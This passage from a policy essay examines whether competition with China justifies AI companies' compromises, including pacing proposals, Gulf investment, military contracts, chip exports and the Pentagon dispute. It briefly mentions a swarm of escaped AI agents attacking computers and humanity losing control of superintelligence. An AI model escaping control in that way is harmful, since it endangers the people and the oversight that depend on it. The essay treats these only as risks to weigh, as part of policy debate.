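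His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He warns that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

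Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and had begun working with such evaluators by November. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI improves itself. To limit that speed, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

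Amodei also revealed the six-week training delay in the essay, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until January. Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the decision.

Forecasters doubt that these steps gain much time. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to test the waiting periods. In that model, a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model,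 which is only slightly worse. The waits still gain more time than the training delay, probably because they recur with every new AI model.

Even the 60-day rule would thus provide only about four months of the year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous models, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

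All these figures come from models that nobody can yet check, and they measure only the time gained. Even six weeks can be useful if Anthropic finds and fixes a serious flaw in that time. The delay also provides some evidence about commercial pressure. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their offering price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. Investors did not punish the company for slowing down, though perhaps only because they expected the delay to cost very little.

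Some people object to a frontier developer setting the pace. According to Parekh, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, opposed calls to slow down before Amodei's first essay appeared. Karpf agrees that regulation should restrain the race but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A limit that slows everyone equally also tends to keep the leader in front, and Anthropic was the leader at the time.

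### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits over time, but only after developers have shown that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

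Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity.

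The two companies' proposals would affect a lead differently. A speed limit on American developers shortens their lead gradually, and only if Chinese developers face no similar limit. A ceiling on ability lets every follower catch up once the leader reaches it. The Chinese government may accept a ceiling more readily, but anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster will worry about what happens once the two sides are level.

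### The objection that slowing down helps China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump, who said that week that whoever wins AI wins. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had made the same objection to a proposed ban on superintelligence, warning that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). The institute pointed out that shortly after the ban's supporters published their statement, Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

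The objection applies to a country that slows down alone, and how strong it is depends on how much that country slows. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has a tenfold advantage in compute and that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%". If that meant losing 2% of America's compute, the advantage would shrink from tenfold to 9.8-fold. According to the post, most supporters of a complete pause want China to pause too.

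In June 2026, the American government suspended Anthropic's best models. Parekh recalls that the suspension lasted 20 days and that the government then restricted OpenAI's models too. In official tests the following month, the best Chinese model was still well behind in hacking. The companies could keep developing models during the suspension, so this shows only that America can keep its lead through a short interruption in sales.

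Anthropic's own measures are similarly small. If the training delay gains only a few days, it can't help China much or do much for safety. The criticism that it is reckless towards China is therefore inconsistent with the criticism that it is trivial for safety.

If America alone halted AI development for a year or more, a Chinese developer six months behind could in principle catch up, although it would progress more slowly without new American models to copy. Amodei wants to guard against this through strict export controls and by slowing down no more than the lead allows. Lifland would take a bigger risk. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would have America resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

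### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Supporters of a lead also say it helps in negotiations, as Treasury Secretary Bessent did in May. During a Chinese state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded the steps in a footnote to his November essay.

The hotline had not led to an agreement on pacing by the end of November. Amodei still listed coordination with China as something the United States should pursue, and Lifland still urged the two countries to negotiate a slowdown. But a hotline is a sensible place to start. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and attacked computers in China, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Either side could give such a warning without revealing much about its models.

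A limit on AI development would need much more openness. Katzke and Futerman draw on research into why arms control is rare, which found that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. AI in general is a poor candidate for arms control because armies and businesses use the same models. They think superintelligence is a better candidate, since building it would take very large data centres that inspectors could recognise, and governments could keep their military systems in separate buildings. Inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

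The lead itself may be a larger obstacle to coordination. Amodei wants America to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls, which means asking China to accept limits from a weaker position that America intends to preserve. Bauschard asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei hopes for. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks America should use the threat of slowing China's AI development to secure a mutual deal. On that view, a lead makes the world safer mainly if America is willing to give up some of it in a deal.

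## Compromises the argument has been used to defend

The Proportion premise is that the gains from a particular compromise outweigh the losses, so it has to be tested case by case. Technology companies have cited the rivalry with China to defend taking money from dictatorships, dropping limits on military use, training on copyrighted books, fighting regulation and even selling chips to China. It is usually easy to establish what each company gave up but harder to find out whether the compromise helped against China, and the companies have rarely tried to show that it did.

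### Gulf money for Anthropic

Anthropic initially turned down Saudi money, and Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that it ruled out investment from the whole Gulf region on moral and national security grounds. In July 2025, Amodei told employees in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. In the message, which WIRED obtained and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes, he put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that staying on the frontier without it would be "substantially harder". He acknowledged that the deals would enrich dictators and, according to The American Bazaar, wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

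The memo is more candid than most of what developers publish. It describes the downside and applies the Need premise to one source of money. Amodei also proposed limiting Anthropic to a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", which presumably meant that the investors would get a share of the profits but no board seat and no promise of data centres in their countries. He did not think this limit removed the whole problem. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* quotes him conceding that an authoritarian government would gain "some soft power" over the company. A company that hopes to raise more money from an investor has a reason not to offend them, even if they have no votes.

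MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic too.

The Intercept criticises Anthropic for condemning conduct in China that it tolerates in a part-owner. The UAE has no political parties, free press or open elections, and people there can be sentenced to life imprisonment or death for speech that damages "national unity". The Emirati government also uses AI for surveillance. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, an AI company that helped found MGX. A researcher at the University of Toronto has linked G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the government reportedly used to spy on people. A former G42 engineer said that AI analysed every call and message on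 the app for activity the government considered suspicious. Anthropic's *2028* accuses the Chinese Communist Party of similar conduct and warns about authoritarian governments in general, but doesn't mention the Emirati investment.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor interviewed by The Intercept, concludes that Anthropic's case against authoritarianism is more a cynical policy position than a sincere belief. He thinks AI companies present their profits as a matter of national security so that Washington will regulate them lightly. This motive fits some of Anthropic's competitors better than Anthropic, which has asked for a law that would let the government block the company's own releases. Even if Anthropic were hypocritical, it could still be right about China.

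The best reply to the criticism is that selling shares to a dictatorship is much less dangerous than selling it technology. A shareholder can profit from Anthropic's models without getting the chips or the weights. The UAE has no frontier developer, so a profit on Anthropic shares doesn't bring it much closer to dominating AI. Abu Dhabi's state funds already manage well over $1 trillion, and its rulers could pay for surveillance without Anthropic's help. If the money kept a careful American company at the frontier, the sale may have been good for the world. Even The Intercept grants that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

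This reply is weakened by the fact that the smaller the investment was, the less Anthropic needed it. If MGX put $1 billion into the May round, it would own about 0.1% of the company, too little to have much influence, but the money would pay for only about nine days of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate. If MGX put in $20 billion, nearly a third of the round, Anthropic would find it much harder to replace the money or ignore MGX's wishes.

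Amodei's claim that Anthropic needed the money was plausible when he made it, since the company spent more than twice its revenue in 2025. But it raised $13 billion two months after the memo, and by the following May investors were offering it more than it could spend. It accepted Abu Dhabi's money in that May round as well. Anthropic could almost certainly have found another buyer for MGX's shares, given that it raised $79 billion from the public in November, though its defenders can point to the hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised to pay for computing. The investment has also enriched Abu Dhabi, as Amodei expected. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to nearly $1.5 trillion at its listing, so whatever MGX invested at the start of the year had more than tripled in value.

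Selling Gulf companies access to AI models may matter more than selling them shares, because a company with a history in surveillance could do more harm with a frontier model than with profits from shares in an AI developer. The Intercept found from internet records that G42 and MGX had both configured their systems to let staff use Claude. The records don't show what the staff use it for.

### OpenAI, xAI and data centres in the Gulf

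MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor, so one authoritarian government has a share in three of the five American frontier developers. Qatar's fund has invested in both xAI and Anthropic, and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, has invested in xAI. Anthropic therefore can't claim that accepting MGX's money kept it from going to less careful competitors, because MGX invested in them too.

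OpenAI and xAI have gone further than selling shares. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, the first project in a programme it had presented as a way to spread democratic AI. That November, xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN.

The strategic case for such projects is that Gulf states will turn to China if America refuses to sell them AI. There is some evidence for this. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, so American companies drew an important customer away from Chinese suppliers. But a data centre gives the host government more power over the company than shares do. The government controls the electricity, the police and the courts around the building, and in a crisis it could threaten to cut off the company or take the chips. A purely financial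 investment avoids these dangers, so Amodei's limit has some value if Anthropic keeps to it.

### Weapons and military customers

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that two senior Google executives referred at the time to a "global competition" in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead".

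Google did not need the money from the contracts the Pentagon offered it, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that July, which were worth up to $200 million each, less than a tenth of 1% of Google's yearly revenue. The defence of the change must therefore be that American forces benefit from having Google as a supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, makes a version of that case in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He thinks the Pentagon made a mistake by relying on a single model, because the best developer changes from month to month. This is a good reason for Google to work with the armed forces. But Google's 2018 principles already allowed it to do so in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and the company has not explained why competition with China required it to drop the ban on weapons.

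Meta made a similar change in November 2024. The licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, had banned military use, and Meta now made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Meta argued that America and other democracies would gain if American open models outcompeted Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence.

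Meta's licence had evidently restrained American contractors more than Chinese researchers, who could download the weights and ignore the terms. Lifting the ban removed that disadvantage, so it may have helped the American side a little. But Meta had created the disadvantage by publishing the weights, and each new open model would be available to both armies. Releasing models openly probably affected the military rivalry more than changing the licence did.

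### Copyrighted text

OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American developers could not use copyrighted text freely, "the race for AI is effectively over". It wanted the government to protect training as fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission or payment. The writers and publishers whose work the models learn from would bear the cost.

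OpenAI was right that Chinese developers would gain if American ones lost access to most books and journalism. But writers mostly want payment, and having to pay for books is different from losing access to them. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta in a lawsuit over its training data because the authors who sued had not presented enough evidence of harm. He nevertheless called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the books were as necessary as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them, since they expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars.

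Anthropic's experience gives some idea of what it costs to pay writers. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for having downloaded about half a million pirated books, and it remained at the frontier. A year later, it was spending roughly that much on computing every two weeks. The settlement covered only past piracy, and licensing everything a model learns from would cost far more and take years to negotiate. A government worried about China could address both problems by setting a standard fee. The rivalry is a reason to make sure developers can get the text, but not a reason for writers to supply it free.

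### Campaigns against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri examines how companies and politicians use the race with China to argue against rules for AI. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the race first and deal with the dangers later.

Abiri found many examples in the advice companies sent to the White House for its 2025 AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic urged the government to remove barriers to federal use of AI and to supply more energy. It warned that developers might otherwise have to move abroad,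 where authoritarian regimes were "already actively courting" them. Four months later, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek money from two authoritarian governments.

This use of the argument predates the current AI boom. In his notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, also warned that America would lose the AI race without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban, although he too wanted America to stay ahead of China.

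Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks what else must be true for deregulation to help. First, the extra speed must produce a lasting lead. Against this, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2025, because the gap on harder tests widened in late 2026. It still counts against the claim that a few months of lighter regulation will secure an advantage for decades.

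The second assumption is that rules slow developers down a great deal. Abiri cites research finding that environmental regulation had generally small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged cleaner inventions. He adds that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. The comparison with older industries is only suggestive, because an AI company can lose its place at the frontier through a delay of weeks. China is a more direct comparison. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's licensing requirement, which Abiri sees as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but they still required companies to file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments. Chinese developers came within months of the frontier under those rules.

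The third assumption is that the country ends up safer overall, which is close to the Net safety premise. Abiri argues that this assumption fails too, because deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda in the near term, and later to biological weapons and AI that nobody can control. Rules such as screening orders for synthetic DNA reduce these dangers whichever country is ahead.

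Many of the rules that developers oppose have little to do with a lead over China. A state law on how chatbots talk to children, for example, could reduce a company's profits without delaying its next model. A developer that cites competition with China to oppose a bill should be able to say which part of its frontier work the bill would slow, and by how much. Few of the submissions that Abiri quotes give these details.

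### Selling chips to China

Nvidia and Anthropic both want the world to build on American technology, but Nvidia concludes that America should sell chips to China, while Anthropic concludes that it should not. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls, went back on sale to China in summer 2025 after the Trump administration had blocked it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

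Anthropic made the opposite case that December. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that America should export its full set of AI products to other countries, with American models running on American chips in American data centres, but should not supply the parts China lacks to build its own set. He argued that the Chinese government wants to make China independent of foreign suppliers and the rest of the world dependent on China, so it would buy American chips only until it could replace them. He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the West filled gaps in Chinese technology until Chinese companies could undercut their rivals abroad.

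Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and were probably produced in about a hundred times the volume. He asked the government not to allow sales to China of the H200, a much better chip than the H20. Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and that the American government would take a quarter of the revenue.

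The disagreement is largely about timing. Selling chips to China helps Chinese AI developers immediately, but it takes several years to weaken Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers. Someone who expects AI to become decisive within a few years, as Amodei does, should therefore oppose the sales. There is more reason to allow them if the contest will last decades and the most widely used technology will win.

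China's reaction in 2025 did not support Huang's argument. Lutnick's word "addicted" angered Chinese officials, reminding them of the opium trade. They told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, Phenomenal World reports. It is hard to make China dependent on chips that its government is determined to replace. Nvidia's supporters can answer that export controls gave China this determination.

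Phenomenal World argues that the controls have failed whether DeepSeek built R1 without American chips or with smuggled ones. But controls can slow a developer without stopping it, and Chinese executives have complained that the chip shortage is slowing them. Both American companies also take the side that suits their business. Nvidia profits from every chip it sells to China, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips and needs a large supply itself. People who agree that America should stay ahead still disagree about whether to sell China the best American chips.

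### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Developers have also refused business because of the rivalry. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies with majority Chinese ownership. It later said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, a substantial sum compared with the $4.5 billion it earned in 2025.

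The ban probably had only a small effect on Chinese AI. Chhabra said in December that no other frontier developer had adopted a similar one, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could presumably buy an American model from another developer. The ban also can't stop customers who lie about who they are, and Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Still, the ban is evidence that Anthropic does not treat all revenue as helping America's side. It covers restricted regions such as China, not all authoritarian states. If G42's staff can use Claude, as the internet records suggest, the UAE is not one of those regions.

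### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's other major refusal involved its own government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept, but Amodei refused on the 26th.

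Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. He had first announced that every military contractor must cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Amodei answered that the law covered only the use of Claude in defence contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). The difference mattered greatly to Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, and their marketplaces bring in nearly half of its revenue.

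Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI signed a contract with the "any lawful use" language. It said it had made clear to the Pentagon that domestic surveillance was already illegal. Nolan reports that many people doubted this protected much, since the government has often claimed that it may legally buy commercial data about Americans in bulk, and intelligence agencies may process data about Americans that they collect "incidentally". OpenAI later admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions on intelligence agencies. Anthropic's refusal and the publicity around it may have helped bring about these restrictions.

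The refusal does not seem to have weakened the American armed forces much. Vincent reports that by 10 September they had moved about 90% of their classified AI work to other suppliers. Michael said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had a reason to praise the replacements. Another official said that using Claude at home took 20 minutes for work that took four hours on government systems, which did not allow staff to build AI agents. The Pentagon's rules for using AI may affect its strength more than its choice of American supplier.

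For the same reason, the refusal gave Americans little direct protection from surveillance. If Anthropic's two exceptions mattered, it was mainly because of the example they set and the terms OpenAI later added.

The competition argument easily explains why Anthropic would turn away Chinese-owned companies, since serving them could help China. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is harder to explain this way. If American military strength against China mattered above everything else, a developer should have given the armed forces whatever the law allowed. Anthropic had to weigh something else, such as the danger of an American government that watches its citizens as China's does. Anyone who accepts the Stakes premise has a reason to care about that danger, but the premise doesn't determine which uses a company should refuse. Anthropic refused two, while OpenAI at first relied on existing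 law.

It is hard to know how much Anthropic was prepared to lose. Hegseth's threat in February could have cut the company off from its most important sellers. An Intercept article said the dispute gave Anthropic "a killer marketing advantage", and investors gave it $65 billion three months later, but Amodei could not count on either at the time. The episode is therefore fairly good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a serious commercial risk. By contrast, Anthropic refused Gulf money only until its leaders decided they needed it.

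### The supply chain dispute in court

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon under two laws and won one case. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that a supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to use the disagreement to make other agencies cut ties with Anthropic or to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that a government appeal was likely.

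The other case concerned a designation under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation abroad. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the judges' view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for regulating AI.

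On this reasoning, a developer's control over its own model is a possible threat to the customer. A general who relies on Claude has reason to worry that Anthropic could change it during a war. But every developer that updates its models has that power, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work. If the ruling stands,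 other developers will know that refusing the Pentagon can lose them both the contract and their business with its contractors, so fewer are likely to refuse.

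## Whether the argument can justify almost any compromise

The Proportion premise should prevent the competition argument from justifying every compromise, because it allows a compromise only when the benefit exceeds the harm. Whether it does so depends on how large the benefit and harm are and how well anyone can estimate them.

Let *dp* be the fall in the chance of authoritarian dominance that a compromise causes, and *L* the loss that such dominance would bring. Let *dq* be the rise it causes in the chance of an AI catastrophe, and *M* the loss from that catastrophe. Let *h* be the direct harm, for example to writers whose books a developer copies without payment. A company should accept the compromise only if

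*dp* × *L* > *dq* × *M* + *h*

This is a shorter form of the inequality that combines all six premises, where *dp* appears as *p* × *q* and *dq* as *p* × *r*. In the shorter form, *dq* also includes any risk the compromise creates directly, such as the risk from a shorter safety test.

In the table, *L* and *M* are both 1,000,000. All the numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter.

| *dp* | *dq* | *h* | Gain | Cost | Accept? |
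|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | ignored | 100 | 200 | 100 | yes |
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 100 | 200 | 300 | no |
| 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 100 | 400 | 300 | yes |
| 0.002 | ignored | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | yes |

A company that considers only competition with China can accept the compromise if it lowers the chance of dominance (*dp*) by 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. If the compromise also raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.0002, the company should refuse it. If *dp* is then doubled to 0.0004, the company can accept it again.

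### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

Even if the direct harm were ten times as large, a *dp* just above 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, would outweigh it. The harms of leaving writers unpaid, breaking a promise or paying dividends to a dictator are all small compared with a million, so a developer can defend any of these acts by saying that it might help to stop China from winning.

The conclusion then depends on *dp* and *dq*, which nobody can measure. To detect a fall from 10% to 9.98%, a researcher would have to observe tens of millions of comparable histories, but only one exists. Informed people's estimates of the total chance of an AI catastrophe include 10% and 15%, a gap 250 times as large as the *dq* in the example.

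It can even be unclear whether a compromise would reduce or increase the danger. One that strengthens the American lead might lower the chance of Chinese dominance, but by Katzke and Futerman's argument it could also provoke a war.

A company also cannot easily treat *L* as enormous and *M* as modest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* compares people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world with people who expect humanity to lose control of it. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree mainly about whether its operators could control it. The power that makes *L* so large also makes *M* large, and only confidence that the operators could control the AI justifies a low *dq*. Other experts expect AI to replace a great deal of human work without upsetting the military balance. If they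 are right, both losses are far smaller and ordinary harms matter again.

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, could apply the same reasoning to American companies. Zhang reports that Liu fears a future like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority.

### Interested judges and moving baselines

The company that makes the estimates also profits from accepting the compromise. When *dp* and *dq* are both 0.0002, it should refuse. But raising its estimate of *dp* by slightly more than 0.0001 would let it accept, and no outsider could prove the higher estimate wrong.

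The argument can justify almost any compromise even when the people making it are honest. *Political Action* (1973), a paper by the American political theorist Michael Walzer, describes an honest candidate who can win an election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local party boss. Walzer suggests that the candidate may wonder whether the campaign or his own candidacy makes the deal tempting. Executives who cite the national interest have reason to doubt their own motives in the same way. As Karpf notes, Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion in the weeks before Amodei proposed rules for the industry.

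Each concession also changes the standard by which people judge the next one. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, traces this in Britain's bombing of Germany. In June 1940 a directive forbade indiscriminate bombing. That November, after a German raid on Coventry, commanders told crews simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 they required crews to aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Walzer calls the policy a crucial precedent for the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and then for the atomic bombs.

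Changing a company policy is far less serious than killing civilians, but Anthropic also loosened its safety framework step by step, from allowing an exception for extreme emergencies to removing its promise to pause.

Small errors add up over such a sequence. Suppose a company makes 20 compromises, each with a *dp* of 0.0002 and an *h* of 100, and each time treats *dq* as zero because it is too small to notice. If the true *dq* is 0.00015, each compromise gains 200 and costs 250. After 20 of them, the company has raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, though no single decision looked dangerous.

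The claimed benefits also add up, so outsiders can check the total. With five American developers at the frontier, any one of them may lower the chance of a Chinese lead by only about 0.6 percentage points. If a company claims that each compromise lowers that chance by 0.02 percentage points, it will have claimed its entire benefit after about 30 compromises.

People who use the argument also rarely name a result that would prove it wrong. A company can treat Chinese progress as a reason to hurry, and if Chinese models fall behind, it can say that hurrying worked. Waiting for the outcome would not show whether the argument was right. In his 1973 paper, Walzer discusses a view he finds in the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a good result can justify a terrible act afterwards. He replies that actual results almost certainly have many causes, which may have come together by chance. If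 China never dominates the world, every American developer will be able to claim some of the credit without anyone knowing which of them deserve it.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The American atomic bomb project continued after its original justification had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, worked on it at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. As Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an American ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany.

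Late in 1944 it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist to leave it for moral reasons. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August.

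Rotblat later described why others had stayed. Most often they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that these scientists with a social conscience were a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman, one of the younger physicists, said decades later that when Germany was defeated, it had not occurred to him to reconsider why he was continuing.

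Some of these reasons were respectable, and a quick end to the war with Japan could alone have justified the work. But many of the scientists had come to Los Alamos for a different reason, and few of them seem to have asked whether they would have joined for the new one. A frontier developer could change reasons just as easily. If China agreed to slow down, the company could cite careless American competitors, cures for diseases or its obligations to shareholders instead.

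The comparison has limits. China still has capable AI developers, whereas Germany had given up on building a bomb. A government at war ran the Manhattan Project, and it had more authority to impose risks than a private company has. Rotblat also did not claim to have found a reliable safeguard, and wrote forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

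Today's researchers can at least speak more freely. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a file accusing Rotblat of spying, which Rotblat showed to be largely invented. The chief then insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Coxon, by contrast, explained his resignation from Anthropic in public. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces Coxon's first post, in which he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

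### Replies to the objection

An argument that people abuse may still be sound. The philosopher Avishai Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, makes this point about Munich, where in 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Politicians have since misused the comparison by treating lesser threats as early forms of great ones, as when the British prime minister Anthony Eden called Egypt's president Nasser "Mussolini on the Nile". Margalit still believes that nobody should have signed the Munich Agreement. Similarly, self-serving warnings about China don't make its government harmless, but anyone who compares it to the great tyrannies has to show that the comparison fits.

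Refusing a compromise can also hurt people. If Walzer's candidate turns down the party boss and loses, the people who needed him to win will suffer. A developer that turns down money may lose its place to a more careless one. Amodei began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and patients could also die if AI is delayed. These harms should be counted, but most of the medical benefits don't depend on which country leads, so they are a stronger reason to build AI in general than to win a race.

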